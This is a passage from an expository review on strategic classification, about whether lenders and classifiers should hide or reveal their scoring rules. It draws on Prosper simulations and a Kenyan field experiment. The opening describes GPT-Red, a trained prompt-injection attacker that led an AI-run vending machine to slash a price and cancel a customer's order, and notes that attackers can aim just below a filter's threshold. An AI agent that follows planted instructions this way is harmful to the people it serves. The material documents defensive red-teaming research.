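OpenAI used self-play on a much larger scale in *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026), training an attacker with about as much computing as it uses for the reinforcement-learning stage of its main models. The attacker specialises in prompt injection, in which someone plants instructions in material that a model reads while working for someone else. It trained against many defenders at once, because against a single defender it tended to settle on a narrow range of attacks. In a smaller trial, later versions of an attacker were better at beating nearly every version of the defender, which suggests that the attacker was improving overall and not just cycling through the same strategies. When OpenAI tested GPT-Red on a vending machine run by an AI system in its office, GPT-Red cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents and cancelled another customer's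 order.

Wallace and colleagues then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. In tests built from material they had kept out of its training, the model resisted between just over 50% and 89% of attacks. In scenarios from a 2025 competition, fewer than 4% of GPT-Red's new attacks on GPT-5.6 succeeded, and the model withstood all the human competitors' original attacks. These last two results are less impressive than they look, because GPT-5.6 had trained on GPT-Red's attacks and the competitors had been attacking older models. Wallace and colleagues prove nothing about an equilibrium, and they write that robustness "remains far from solved".

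### What developers publish and what they hold back

Anthropic publishes much of its filters' design. Sharma and colleagues publish the constitution for chemical weapons, the structure of the classifiers and the limits they set on false refusals, but they omit some details "to preserve system security". Cunningham and colleagues publish the weights for combining the two scores, and they describe thresholds by their effect, such as refusing 0.1% of the conversations in a public collection. They also quote OpenAI's account of the first stage of its biology filter, a fast classifier that decides only whether a conversation concerns biology.

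Groups that study self-play tend to share more. Liu et al., Wen et al. and Paulus et al. all release their code. Liu et al. accept that people could use the attacks their method generates against less secure models, but argue that developers have to find weaknesses before they can fix them.

As with the spam thresholds, an attacker who knows the exact cut-off can aim just below it. That is a reason to keep it secret, though a patient attacker can still learn much about it by trial and error. Anthropic's testers in 2025 knew the general design of the prototype, which is part of the full knowledge that adaptive tests of image classifiers require. If they lacked the details that the paper omits, the filter faced an easier test than it would if those details leaked.

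These tests can't show how much the secrecy helps, because neither Sharma and colleagues nor Cunningham and colleagues report comparing testers who had the withheld details with testers who did not. Anthropic could estimate the price of opacity for these filters by giving the details to a randomly chosen half of the testers in its next bounty programme.

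## Lenders that hide or partly reveal a scoring rule

Credit-scoring companies also keep their formulas secret, but most of the people they score are not attackers. They want a loan, many would repay it, and they follow whatever advice they can find on raising their scores. For example, opening another credit card can make a borrower look safer by lowering the share of available credit in use. Secrecy does not stop this, because people respond to what they believe the formula is. They can also improve their guesses. In Germany, a campaign collected credit records from volunteers to try to reconstruct the formula of the credit bureau SCHUFA.

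A lender has to choose between revealing its scoring rule and leaving applicants to guess at it. Applicants who guess can harm the lender more than applicants who know the rule, even when their guesses are good.

### Raising the bar

In 2016, Moritz Hardt and three colleagues formulated this problem in the way most later work does and called it strategic classification. Like the Stackelberg spam filter, it is a game in which the designer commits to a rule and the people judged by that rule respond. In *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (2021), Ghalme, Nair and colleagues start from this model and ask what happens if applicants cannot see the rule.

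The rule $f$ takes an applicant's features and returns $+1$ for approval or $-1$ for refusal. Changing the features from $x$ to $u$ costs $c(x,u)$. An applicant who starts at $x$ presents

$$\Delta_f(x) \in \arg\max_{u}\ \{f(u) - c(x,u)\}$$

Approval is worth 2 more than refusal. Applicants therefore change their features only if the lender would otherwise refuse them and they can reach approval for less than 2. The correct decision $h(x)$ depends on the original features, because moving debt between cards does not make anyone more likely to repay. The lender's error is the share of applicants it gets wrong once they have responded:

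$$\mathrm{err}(f,f) = \mathbb{P}\big[h(x) \neq f(\Delta_f(x))\big]$$

Suppose applicants' scores follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the lender should approve only those who start at 0 or above. Each extra point costs an applicant 1, and applicants will spend up to 2 to be approved. If the lender publishes a cut-off of 0, everyone who starts between −2 and 0 raises their score to 0, and the lender wrongly approves 47.7% of all applicants. If it publishes a cut-off of 2, it makes no mistakes, because qualified applicants who start below 2 raise their scores to 2, while unqualified applicants would have to spend more than 2 to reach it.

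This accuracy requires all qualified applicants, except the few who start above 2, to spend something to get an approval they deserved anyway. The average cost for a qualified applicant is about 1.2, more than half of what approval is worth.

### A guess that is slightly wrong

Suppose the lender keeps the cut-off at 2 but hides it. Applicants look at how the lender treated other people and estimate the cut-off at 1.9. That is a good estimate, since the real and estimated rules give different decisions only for scores between 1.9 and 2, where 0.6% of applicants start. But everyone who needs a higher score now raises it only to 1.9. The lender refuses them all, along with the people who started between 1.9 and 2 and saw no need to raise their scores. It wrongly refuses 47.7% of all applicants, though it would have made no mistakes if it had published the same rule.

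Ghalme and colleagues use two sets to explain how this happens. Let $\hat f$ be the applicants' estimate of the rule. The disagreement set $S$ contains the features on which the two rules differ, and the enlargement set $E$ contains the applicants whose outcome changes because they respond to the estimate:

$$S = \{x : f(x) \neq \hat f(x)\}, \qquad E = \{x : f(\Delta_f(x)) \neq f(\Delta_{\hat f}(x))\}$$

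$E$ can be far larger than $S$ because applicants change their features. They make as little effort as they can, so they gather just past the point where they think approval begins, which is where a small error in the estimate matters most.

An estimate that is too high does less damage. Applicants who estimate the cut-off at 2.1 go slightly further than they need to, and the lender approves them. The only qualified people it refuses are the 4.0% of all applicants who start between 0 and 0.1 and think that approval is out of reach.

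If $\mathrm{err}(f,\hat f)$ is the lender's error when applicants respond to the estimate, the price of opacity is

$$\mathrm{POP} = \mathrm{err}(f,\hat f) - \mathrm{err}(f,f)$$

In the example it is 47.7 percentage points if applicants guess 1.9 and 4.0 points if they guess 2.1.

Hiding a rule never wins approval for anyone whom the lender would refuse under disclosure. Such people have no affordable way to satisfy the real rule, and a wrong guess does not create one. Everyone in $E$ therefore loses an approval. Some of them are qualified, which adds to the lender's error, and some are not, which reduces it:

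$$\mathrm{POP} = \mathbb{P}(x \in E,\ \text{qualified}) - \mathbb{P}(x \in E,\ \text{unqualified})$$

The unqualified people in $E$ are people the lender would have approved by mistake under disclosure, so their share cannot exceed its error under disclosure. It follows that

$$\mathrm{POP} \ \ge\ \mathbb{P}(x \in E) - 2\,\mathrm{err}(f,f)$$

Hiding the rule must increase the lender's error if the enlargement set $E$ contains more than twice as many applicants as the lender misclassifies when the rule is public. Suppose a lender with a public rule misclassifies 5% of applicants, and hiding the rule changes the outcome for 12%. At most 5% can be unqualified people it now rightly refuses, so at least 7% are qualified people it now wrongly refuses, and its error rate rises by at least 2 percentage points. Ghalme and colleagues split the error under a public rule into the error of the best possible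 rule and the extra error from learning on limited data. Collecting more data reduces the second part, so a smaller $E$ is enough to guarantee that hiding the rule increases the lender's error.

They simulated the one-score example, with each applicant fitting their own estimate to some past decisions. With very few decisions, the price was about 0.5. It fell as applicants saw more and levelled off near 0.3 at around 100, although their estimates were already very accurate by about 30. The arithmetic above may explain this. If estimates are as likely to be 0.1 too low as 0.1 too high, the average price is about 0.26. Making both errors smaller barely changes it, because even a slightly low estimate leaves applicants short of the score they need. In a related simulation with one feature, the price was about 0.35 in roughly half the runs and zero in the rest.

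The price of opacity cannot exceed 0.5 in this example, because only half of the applicants are qualified and only they can be wrongly refused. Ghalme and colleagues write that it can come arbitrarily close to 1 if the scores are tightly bunched, but under their own formula it cannot when half the applicants are unqualified. This mistake does not affect their main result.

### Loans on Prosper

Ghalme and colleagues tested the idea on 20,222 loan requests from Prosper, a website where people lend money to one another. They used six features, including the applicant's available credit, the size of the loan and the total number of credit inquiries. The lender used the algorithm that Hardt and colleagues had designed for applicants who know the rule. An ordinary linear rule got 84% of cases right on unaltered data, and the lender was about as accurate when the simulated applicants knew its rule.

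Hiding the rule lowered accuracy by about 9 percentage points when each applicant learned from only a few examples. The lender had raised its threshold because it expected applicants to adapt, but most of their changes fell short, so its accuracy was as low as if nobody had changed anything. With 4,096 examples per applicant, accuracy was still about 4 points lower, and few real borrowers know the details of that many other people's loan applications.

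Cautious applicants might aim a little beyond the estimated cut-off to be safe. Ghalme and colleagues also tested this, letting applicants spend up to 1% or 10% of their maximum budget on a safety margin. The gap closed only with the larger margin and about 1,000 examples.

With the rule hidden and few examples available, the lender refused roughly half of the qualified applicants it would have approved had it disclosed the rule. About half the sample counted as qualified, so these refusals alone would lower accuracy by about 20 points. Accuracy fell by only 9 points, so hiding the rule probably also kept out many unqualified applicants. A lender that looks only at accuracy could miss how many qualified applicants it refuses.

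Ghalme and colleagues used Prosper's former social network to study how an applicant's friends could affect the result. They assumed that people learned from the applications of their friends and their friends' friends. One user had features good enough for approval, but the lender had refused all but one of the people she could learn from. Her estimate of the scoring rule was so poor that she changed her features for the worse, and the lender refused her. Another user could have gained approval with little effort but wrongly concluded that it would take too much. People with few connections, or with the wrong ones, are thus at a disadvantage unrelated to whether they would repay.

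These figures depend on several of the researchers' choices. An applicant counted as qualified if Prosper had graded the request B or better, so the lender was trying to reproduce another company's prediction rather than predict repayment. The data included only requests that had attracted enough money to go ahead. One of the six features applicants could alter was the length of their credit history, which nobody can extend at will. The applicants' responses came from a formula. Learning how people really respond takes a field test, such as the one economists ran in Kenya with a score based on phone use.

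### A lender that expects wrong guesses

The lender in these experiments hides its rule but sets the cut-off as if everyone knew it. Ghalme and colleagues call such a lender optimistic, and they study it because nearly all the available methods assume that applicants know the rule. A lender that allowed for applicants' wrong guesses about the rule might do better.

The table gives the lender's error in the one-score example for three cut-offs. In the last two columns, the lender hides the rule, and applicants guess a cut-off 0.1 below or above the one it has chosen.

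| Cut-off | Rule public | Guess 0.1 too low | Guess 0.1 too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | 47.7% | 0% | 47.1% |
| **1.9** | 4.0% | 47.1% | 0% |
| **2** | 0% | 47.7% | 4.0% |

With a cut-off of 0, the price of opacity is negative for both guesses. A lender that has not raised its cut-off approves many unqualified applicants when the rule is public, so hiding the rule can only help. If applicants guess low, the lender makes no errors, because everyone who tries to game the rule falls just short. Ghalme and colleagues also found a negative price in a simulation with a different distribution of scores, and it stayed negative however many examples the applicants saw. Secrecy can therefore help a lender that has ignored gaming, even though it can harm one that has prepared for it.

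A lender that knew which way applicants would err could avoid all mistakes by using a cut-off of 0 if they guess low and 1.9 if they guess high. If it prepared for the wrong error, it would make mistakes about 47.1% of applicants. Publishing a cut-off of 2 also avoids all mistakes, and the lender doesn't need to predict what applicants will believe. Ghalme and colleagues show more generally that the lender should minimise $\mathrm{err}(f, R(f))$, where $R(f)$ is the estimate that applicants form when the lender uses $f$. The lender can learn a nearly optimal rule given enough data and a reasonably simple set of rules, but it has to know $R$, which they consider less realistic.

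Even a correct prediction of applicants' guesses may not stay correct. If the hidden cut-off is 0 and applicants guess low, unqualified applicants spend up to 2 each on raising their scores and get nothing for it. Some of them will talk to people the lender approved, and the next group of applicants will guess differently.

### Applicants who learn from past rules

Lenders also change their rules over time. *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (Shao, Xie and Yang, 2025) studies a lender that sees applicants one at a time and can revise its rule after each. Applicants do not know the current rule, but they know the earlier ones, as students do when universities publish last year's admission scores. They respond to a weighted average of these earlier rules, where each step back in time multiplies a rule's weight by a factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1.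 Only the most recent past rule matters if $\gamma$ is close to 0, while old rules count almost as much as new ones if it is close to 1.

A lender that hides its rules can make $1/(1-\gamma)$ times as many mistakes as one that announces each rule. Suppose a lender has long approved people who show a savings account, then discovers that a steady salary is the better sign, and every qualified applicant could show either. If it announces the change, they all show their salaries. If it says nothing, they keep showing savings until the new rule has more than half the weight in the average. That weight is $1-\gamma^n$ after $n$ decisions, so the lender wrongly refuses seven people before applicants switch when $\gamma = 0.9$, and 69 when $\gamma = 0.99$.

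Hiding the rule also makes it harder for the lender to learn from its mistakes. When the rule is public, people who cannot get approved have no reason to change their features, so if the lender refuses someone and later finds they were qualified, it knows what a qualified applicant of that kind looks like. When the rule is hidden, the refused applicant may have changed their features in the hope of approval, and the lender sees a profile that several kinds of people could have presented. If as many as $k$ kinds can present the same profile, the number of mistakes can grow by a factor of $k$. Shao and colleagues find that this factor also appears under a public rule if people with no chance of approval change their features anyway, so the usual case for disclosure depends partly on those people leaving their features unchanged.

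Their algorithm keeps the number of mistakes within the product of the two factors, apart from a logarithmic term. They prove that each factor is sometimes unavoidable, but not that a lender ever has to face both at once. If there are only a few possible rules, a cautious lender can do better by approving anyone who satisfies at least one rule it has not yet eliminated.

All of this describes the worst case, in which applicants arrive in whatever order causes the most mistakes and the lender does not randomise. Shao and colleagues also assume that some rule would make no mistakes if the lender used it throughout. Secrecy cannot improve on that, so their model leaves out any benefit a lender might hope to gain from secrecy and measures only how far it slows the lender's learning. Secrecy would have little of this effect on a lender whose rule has not changed for years, because the past rules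 that applicants know would be the same as the current one. An exception is that some applicants may experiment. Shao and colleagues show that if applicants choose at random, favouring whatever worked before, mistakes can continue without limit even with just two possible rules.

### Revealing part of the rule

A lender can also say something true about its rule without revealing all of it. Some lenders tell clients that they don't consider collateral, for example, and an employer may tell candidates which topics an interview will cover. In the model of Cohen, Sharifi-Malvajerdi and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Strategic Classification*, applicants start with a shared belief about how likely each possible rule is. The lender announces a set $H$ of rules that must include the real one. Applicants drop every rule outside $H$, scale up the probabilities of the rest, and choose the features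 $x'$ that maximise

$$\mathbb{P}\big[h'(x') = 1 \mid h' \in H\big] - c(x,x')$$

Here $h'$ is a rule drawn from the applicants' updated belief, and approval is worth 1. The lender chooses $H$ to make its decisions as accurate as possible. It must tell the truth, unlike the bank in the earlier lending model, which announced one weight and secretly used another.

Suppose the lender checks only one part of an applicant's record and publishes a list of $k$ parts that it might check. Applicants think each part on the list is equally likely to be checked. Tidying one part costs a qualified applicant 0.2 and an unqualified one 0.6, because unqualified applicants' records are in a worse state. The lender approves an applicant if the part it checks is tidy, so each tidy part adds $1/k$ to the chance of approval.

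If the list has one item, every applicant finds it worthwhile to tidy it, and the lender approves them all. With two items, each adds 0.5, which is more than 0.2 but less than 0.6, so qualified applicants tidy both, unqualified applicants tidy neither, and the lender makes no mistakes. Lists of three or four items work equally well. With six items, each adds only 0.17, so nobody tidies anything and the lender refuses everyone. An intermediate amount of information is best here because it makes preparation worthwhile only for the people the lender wants.

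Cohen and colleagues prove that partial disclosure can beat full disclosure even when the lender uses the rule that works best when fully disclosed. In their example, two-thirds of applicants are qualified and the rest can imitate them at a cost of 0.75. The best public rule approves everyone and is right two-thirds of the time. If the lender leaves open the possibility that it will approve nobody, imitation is worthwhile only for people who think there is more than a 75% chance that the real rule is the one in use.

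The best partial disclosure is never worse than full disclosure of the same rule, since revealing everything is one of the options. But to find it, the lender must know what applicants believe. In the example with the list, suppose applicants hear that the lender nearly always checks card balances. Unqualified applicants who think a balance check 90% likely will pay 0.6 to tidy their balances, and the lender will approve them, so the list achieves nothing. Even a lender that knows applicants' beliefs may find the calculation hard. Cohen and colleagues prove that choosing the best disclosure is NP-hard for arbitrary beliefs, even if applicants differ only in a single measure of how qualified they are. They give efficient solutions for cases where applicants consider all the rules equally likely.

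In 2006 the economist Edward Lazear analysed a similar choice, whether teachers should announce what a test will cover. Suppose a test covers two of ten topics, and knowing a topic that comes up is worth 1 to a student. If the topics are secret, learning any one of them is worth 0.2 on average. A student for whom learning a topic takes effort equivalent to 0.1 will then study all ten, but only two if the teacher announces them. If the effort is equivalent to 0.5, the student will study none when the topics are secret and two when they are announced. Lazear concluded that announcing the content works better for students who find learning difficult, and secrecy for those who find it easy. He applied the same argument to speeding. If there are too few police to deter drivers everywhere, it is better to reveal where they are.

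Secrecy works against Lazear's teacher when it discourages students who find learning hard, because learning is valuable in itself. A lender, however, benefits when secrecy discourages unqualified borrowers from tidying up their records. If preparation makes borrowers better at repaying, for example by getting them to pay off debts, the lender has some of the teacher's reasons to announce what it checks.

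### Preparing for the worst

Applicants may have no idea how likely each possible rule is. Hikri and Rosenfeld (2026), in *Ambiguous Strategic Classification*, assume that they prepare for the worst. The lender publishes a set $\Gamma$ of possible rules that includes the real one, and each applicant chooses

$$\Delta^{\Gamma}(x) \in \arg\max_{x'}\ \min_{h \in \Gamma}\ \{h(x') - \alpha\, c(x,x')\}$$

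where $\alpha$ sets how heavily the cost weighs. This is robust optimisation by the applicants, with the lender choosing their uncertainty set. They change their features only if they can afford to satisfy every rule in the set. In the example with the list, qualified applicants will tidy up to four parts, at a total cost of 0.8, while unqualified ones can afford only a list of one. The best lists are the same as before, and rumours about what the lender usually checks make no difference to people who want to be certain of approval. They make a great deal of difference to people who are willing to gamble.

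How much a lender gains from ambiguity depends on what it leaves open. Suppose it reveals everything except the cut-off, which it says is between 0 and 2. In the one-score example, applicants who prepare for the worst treat the cut-off as 2. Those who start between 0 and 2 raise their scores to 2, and nobody below 0 can afford to. The lender approves exactly the right people wherever the real cut-off lies in that range, but publishing a cut-off of 2 would have achieved the same result at the same cost to applicants. Hikri and Rosenfeld prove that hiding only the cut-off has the same effect as making manipulation more expensive, and cannot raise the highest accuracy a lender could reach.

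Leaving the weights unspecified can also let a lender separate groups that no single straight line would separate, even though its real rule is linear. A linear rule adds up weighted features and approves people on one side of a straight line. Applicants who must satisfy several such rules at once face a boundary with corners. Some people who start on the wrong side of the real line can change their features enough to reach the area where all the rules approve them, and others cannot.

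Hikri and Rosenfeld tested this on artificial data with simulated applicants. A linear rule trained without regard to gaming classified 62.9% of them correctly, and one trained for full disclosure classified 88.4% correctly. Accuracy rose to 94.5% with a set of two possible rules and to 99.2% with a set of three. The correct answers came from a combination of three linear rules, so a set of three suited this test unusually well.

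They also used American census data to predict whether people had jobs, again with simulated responses. Here the predictor published a range for each weight, and a regulator limited how wide the ranges could be. As the limit rose, accuracy improved and then levelled off, because the training method stopped using the extra width. A rule trained for full disclosure but published with the widest ranges allowed did much worse. Its accuracy soon fell to 50% as the limit rose, no better than chance on this data. When the regulator allowed only very narrow ranges, the new method did no better than this simpler method. The optimistic firm on Prosper failed for much the same reason as the simpler method, because it prepared for informed people and then left them uninformed.

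Too much ambiguity wastes whatever the lender could have gained from people's responses. In the extreme case, the lender could publish its real rule alongside the exact opposite. Nobody can satisfy both, so nobody changes anything, and the lender is left with whatever its linear rule can achieve on unaltered data. A narrower range of possible rules lets qualified people who just miss the real rule's cutoff show that they can meet a demanding standard. But if qualified people find it harder to change their features than unqualified people do, ambiguity will discourage the qualified people instead.

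To be certain of approval, applicants must satisfy every rule the lender might be using. Hikri and Rosenfeld measure the social burden, which is the average cost to qualified people of reaching that certainty. If the lender's actual rule stays the same, adding more possible rules cannot lower the burden. But a lender that can use ambiguity may choose a different rule, and in one simulation the burden fell at first as the set of possible rules grew, then rose moderately. On the employment data, rules with similar accuracy imposed very different burdens.

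A lender that cares only about accuracy has no reason to choose the rule that burdens applicants less. In the example with the list, decisions are perfect with two, three or four items, but each qualified applicant spends 0.4, 0.6 or 0.8 respectively. Hikri and Rosenfeld suggest that regulators should limit how much ambiguity a lender may create and let it choose freely within that limit. A limit of two items would keep this lender's decisions perfect and could save its qualified applicants up to half of what they spend.

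## A phone-based score in Kenya: a field test of disclosure

Ghalme and colleagues' Prosper test used records of loan applicants and simulated their responses with a formula. In 2019 and early 2020, the economists Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight tested rules that anticipate gaming on real people in Nairobi. They paid participants according to the rule's output and told some of them exactly how it worked. To their knowledge, they were the first to put such a rule into use and measure the result (*Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, 2025).

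The researchers modelled the experiment on digital credit, small loans that lenders grant through a phone app after analysing how the applicant uses the phone. About 27% of Kenyan adults had such a loan outstanding at the time. Financial regulations prevented the researchers from lending money, so their app paid people according to what it predicted about them, such as their income.

### A rule that expects people to respond

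The rule pays $\pi(x) = \alpha + \beta'x$, where $x$ lists a person's behaviours over a week, such as calls made and texts sent, and $\beta$ holds the weight on each. Person $i$ has a natural level of behaviour $\underline{x}_i$, and moving away from it has a manipulation cost:

$$c_i(x) = \tfrac12\,(x-\underline{x}_i)'\,C_i\,(x-\underline{x}_i)$$

The cost is quadratic, so each extra text is more trouble than the one before. Someone who knows the rule and wants the largest payment net of this cost will choose

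$$x_i^* = \underline{x}_i + C_i^{-1}\beta$$

If the cost matrix $C_i$ is diagonal, meaning that changing one behaviour doesn't make another easier or harder to change, behaviour $k$ shifts by $\beta_k/c_k$, its weight divided by the cost of changing it.

An ordinary regression chooses the weights that best predict the correct payment $y$ from natural behaviour. The strategy-robust estimator chooses those that will predict it best after people have responded:

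$$\min_{\alpha,\beta}\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\big(y_i - \alpha - \beta'(\underline{x}_i + C_i^{-1}\beta)\big)^2\Big]$$

Despite its name, this is a Stackelberg method, not robust optimisation. It has no uncertainty set and relies on an estimate of the cost of manipulation.

### Dropping the wrong feature

Suppose the correct payment is $y = 3x_1 + 2x_2$, where the two features are independent, each with mean 0 and variance 1. Half of the people never change their behaviour. The other half, the gamers, have a cost of 0.2 for changing the first feature and 3 for changing the second. The first feature is both the better predictor and much easier to fake.

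An ordinary regression gives weights of 3 and 2. Gamers raise the first feature by $3/0.2 = 15$ and the second by $2/3$, which adds 46.3 to their payments. The mean squared error rises from zero to 1,073. Paying everyone the average would have given an error of 13.

LASSO, a common way to make a regression more cautious, adds a penalty proportional to the total size of the weights. Here it lowers both weights by the same amount, so the second feature drops out first and the rule then relies entirely on the feature that people can easily fake. Which feature drops out depends on how well each one predicted in the old data, not on how easily people can change it.

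| Rule | Weight on feature 1 | Weight on feature 2 | What gamers add to their payment | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Ordinary regression** | 3 | 2 | 46.3 | 1,073 |
| **LASSO, as feature 2 drops out** | 1 | 0 | 5 | 20.5 |
| **LASSO, best possible penalty** | 0.47 | 0 | 1.1 | 11.0 |
| **Feature 2 alone** | 0 | 2 | 1.3 | 9.9 |
| **Strategy-robust** | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2 | 7.5 |

The strategy-robust rule keeps both features but puts most of the weight on the second. It also takes 1 off everybody's payment, because gamers are expected to add 2 and cannot be identified. Gamers receive 1 too much on average, and everyone else receives 1 too little.

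Gaming makes the ordinary rule less accurate because some people game better than others. If everyone gamed equally well, the designer could eliminate the error by subtracting 46.3 from every payment under that rule, though people would still waste effort on gaming. A simulation in the online appendix to *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2026) confirms this. Differences in gaming ability can even help if the people the designer wants to reward are also the better gamers. Successful gaming is then evidence in their favour, and the estimator may put more weight on a feature that is easy to fake.

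Refitting does no better here than it did in the game with features A and B. In a simulation with three features, Björkegren and colleagues refitted an ordinary regression after each round of responses. The weight on the feature that was easiest to fake was still alternating between high and low after a thousand rounds. Every refitted rule had a squared error below 2 on the data used to fit it, but above 1,000 in use. The strategy-robust rule's error in use was about 7.

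### Estimating costs from random rewards

The designer in the example knows the manipulation costs, but the researchers in Nairobi had to estimate them by paying people to change their behaviour. They worked with the Busara Center, a local research organisation, to recruit 1,557 adults who owned smartphones. (They had planned for about 1,200 when they registered the study in the AEA RCT Registry, but the budget grew.) Each participant installed an app called Smart Sensing, which ran in the background and turned records of calls, texts, app use, battery level and location into more than 1,000 measures of behaviour.

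The study ran for 27 weeks. In the first 19, the app offered participants a new challenge each Wednesday. In some weeks they didn't have to do anything, so the researchers could see how they normally used their phones. In other weeks the app rewarded a single behaviour, for example with 12 Kenyan shillings (about 12 US cents) for every incoming call, up to 250 shillings. The researchers drew both the behaviour and the size of the reward at random, and a few rewards were negative, so that participants lost money for each text or call. Because of the random draw, the researchers could attribute differences in behaviour to the reward rather than to the kind of person who received it.

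The table lists some of the estimated costs. The last column is one cent divided by the cost, which is the weekly change the model predicts for a person of ordinary skill who earns one cent each time.

| Behaviour | Estimated cost (cents per action squared) | Predicted weekly change at 1 cent each |
|---|---|---|
| **Text sent** | 0.035 | 29 |
| **Text received** | 0.037 | 27 |
| **Text sent or received between 6pm and 10pm** | 0.057 | 18 |
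| **Call made** | 0.48 | 2.1 |
| **Call received** | 1.11 | 0.9 |
| **Different person who texts you** | 6.04 | 0.2 |

Texts are easier to change than calls, and people can change what they do themselves more easily than what others have to do for them. Average call length hardly responded to rewards, and complicated measures, such as daily variation in the number of texts, responded less readily than simple counts. People who described their technical skills as advanced found manipulation about 9% easier. Traits like this left most of the variation between people unexplained, and someone at the 90th percentile of gaming ability found manipulation twice as easy as someone at the 10th.

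Many of the individual estimates are imprecise. For example, a simple regression estimates a response of 24.5 extra texts for each cent of reward, with a standard error of 16.1. Rewarding one behaviour sometimes changed another. When the app paid for missed incoming calls, participants also sent more texts, perhaps asking friends to ring them. Most of these side effects were too uncertain to use, so the researchers set them to zero and used a diagonal cost matrix. Responses rose roughly in proportion to the reward, as quadratic costs imply, although people reacted less to penalties.

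### The test

In the last eight weeks, the app offered participants up to 1,000 shillings, about $10, if it classified them as, for example, high earners or intelligent people. The eight targets also included marital status, technical skill and number of friends. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to a standard rule, fitted with LASSO, or a strategy-robust one, and randomly decided whether to disclose the rule. Under disclosure, participants saw the formula in plain language and had a calculator with sliders that showed what different behaviour would earn. Otherwise they saw only the target and the maximum reward. Once participants had seen the formula for a target, they were not given a later challenge for that target with the formula hidden.

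Each rule used at most three behaviours, partly so that people could read it on a small screen. The standard rule for income started at about $3.01, added 0.625 cents for every call made and 0.065 cents for every text received, and subtracted 0.395 cents for every text sent. The strategy-robust rule did not count texts received. It started at $3.05, added 0.542 cents for every call, and subtracted 0.107 cents for every text sent and 0.121 cents for every evening text.

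Participants who saw the formula tended to change their behaviour in the direction it rewarded. Across all the rules, 75% of the estimated changes were in that direction when the formula was disclosed, compared with 39% when it was hidden and participants had to guess how high earners use their phones.

### What disclosure cost

The researchers measured how far each payment was from what they would have paid had they known the person's true characteristic. The table gives the root mean squared error in dollars, averaged over all the targets.

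| | Standard rule | Strategy-robust rule |
|---|---|---|
| **Weeks without incentives** | 3.66 | 3.74 |
| **Rule hidden** | 3.78 | 3.71 |
| **Rule disclosed, as the model predicted** | 7.78 | 4.02 |
| **Rule disclosed, as measured** | 4.64 | 4.13 |

When hidden, the standard rule had an error of $3.78. Disclosing it raised the error by 23% (standard error 5.9 percentage points). Björkegren and colleagues report that the disclosed strategy-robust rule had an error 9.3% above the same baseline (standard error 4.2 points), and conclude that switching rules reduces the increase in error from disclosure by 59% (standard error 18.7). That baseline is the right one for a lender that now uses a standard rule in secret and is considering publishing a strategy-robust one. Compared with its own hidden version, the strategy-robust rule's error rose by 11%, about half the standard rule's increase.

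When both rules were disclosed, the strategy-robust rule's error, pooled across targets, was 51 cents (11%) lower than the standard rule's ($p = 0.021$). For the income target alone, the gap was 19 cents, which could easily be chance ($p = 0.495$). The income comparison had only 90 disclosed person-weeks for the standard rule and 74 for the strategy-robust one, so the evidence for the method depends on pooling the targets.

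Secrecy improved both rules, so the price of opacity was negative, at about −86 cents for the standard rule and −42 cents for the strategy-robust one. On Prosper, hiding the rule hurt a lender that had prepared for gaming, because the lender had raised its cut-off and applicants then narrowly missed it. The Nairobi experiment had no cut-off, and each extra call added a little to the payment. The strategy-robust rule also countered gaming mainly through smaller weights on behaviours that people could easily change, which does little harm if nobody changes them. In the two-feature example, hiding the strategy-robust rule makes no difference to its error, because without gaming it pays everyone 1 too little. A real digital lender approves people whose scores pass a threshold, so it could still face the problem that Ghalme and colleagues describe, which the Kenyan experiment did not test for.

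### How firm the figures are

The size of the effect depends on the analysis. *Training Machine Learning to Anticipate Manipulation* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2018), an earlier version of the paper, estimated the loss from disclosure at 17% for the standard rule and 6% for the strategy-robust one. The July 2023 revision ranked the two rules in the same order but reported larger losses for both.

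One of the researchers' own checks raises more doubt. It left out participants who had already practised, having earned money in earlier weeks for the same behaviours that a rule later used. The strategy-robust rule still did better under disclosure, with an error of $4.11 against $4.68 for the standard rule. But the standard rule's error when hidden was now $5.12, so disclosing it appeared to reduce the error. The $5.12 figure has a standard error of 45 cents, and the reversal may well be noise. The 2025 paper describes the results of this check as similar, which is true of the comparison between the disclosed rules but not of the effect of disclosure.

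The targets also favoured the method. Björkegren and colleagues chose them partly because the two rules differed enough to compare. They acknowledge that this criterion was missing from their original plan and probably favours targets sensitive to manipulation. The 23% is therefore probably higher than it would be for a typical target. Server failures also disrupted the early weeks of the test, and the researchers had to discard one later week.

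None of the rules predicted income or intelligence well, even before disclosure. Phone use explained about 3% of the variation in either, which the researchers attribute to a small, fairly uniform sample and a short period of observation. Paying everybody the same amount would therefore have been nearly as accurate, and the strategy-robust rule helped mainly by doing less harm once people knew about it.

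The model predicted the disclosed strategy-robust rule's error well but greatly overestimated the standard rule's, predicting $7.78 when the actual figure was $4.64. Its predictions depend heavily on how much people differ in their ability to game a rule. The estimated costs imply that a person of ordinary skill could add only about 5 cents to a payment by gaming the standard income rule, so most of the predicted damage must come from a few people who respond far more than the rest. The researchers chose the parameter for this variation by judgement, making it large enough for the two rules to differ noticeably, and kept it after looking at the first weeks of test results. They suggest that the method works by avoiding rules that are especially easy to game, even when it misjudges how much gaming there will be.

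Even when hidden, the strategy-robust rule did slightly better than the standard rule, by 7 cents ($p = 0.089$), although it had done slightly worse in the weeks without incentives. If that difference is real, part of the gain comes from smaller weights and would appear whether or not anyone understood the rule, as may also have happened with the game-theoretic spam filters. A standard rule with its weights reduced by the same overall amount would have been a useful comparison.

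### Longer exposure, higher stakes and organised fraud

Participants had about six days to respond to each challenge, long enough to send more texts but not to swap advice widely or discover tricks. Payments in the disclosed test averaged between $3.50 and $4, somewhat less than the typical Kenyan digital loan of $4.80. These amounts are realistic for that market, but we can infer little from them about how hard people would work to get a mortgage. Unlike borrowers, participants also didn't have to repay the money.

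The hidden condition was unusually favourable to secrecy, because participants had almost no chance to learn the rule by trial and error. Real lenders face people who can and do learn this way. Björkegren and colleagues cite a 2015 Bloomberg report of a fraudster who spent several months studying one lender's decisions with 30 SIM cards, then took $30,000 in a single day. For someone like that, a second thousand texts may cost little more than the first thousand, so a quadratic cost estimated from individuals with one phone each would be badly wrong. Participants could in principle also have worked together. When the researchers asked outsiders to predict how people would respond to the rewards, one pointed out that two friends could leave a line open all day if the app paid by the second.

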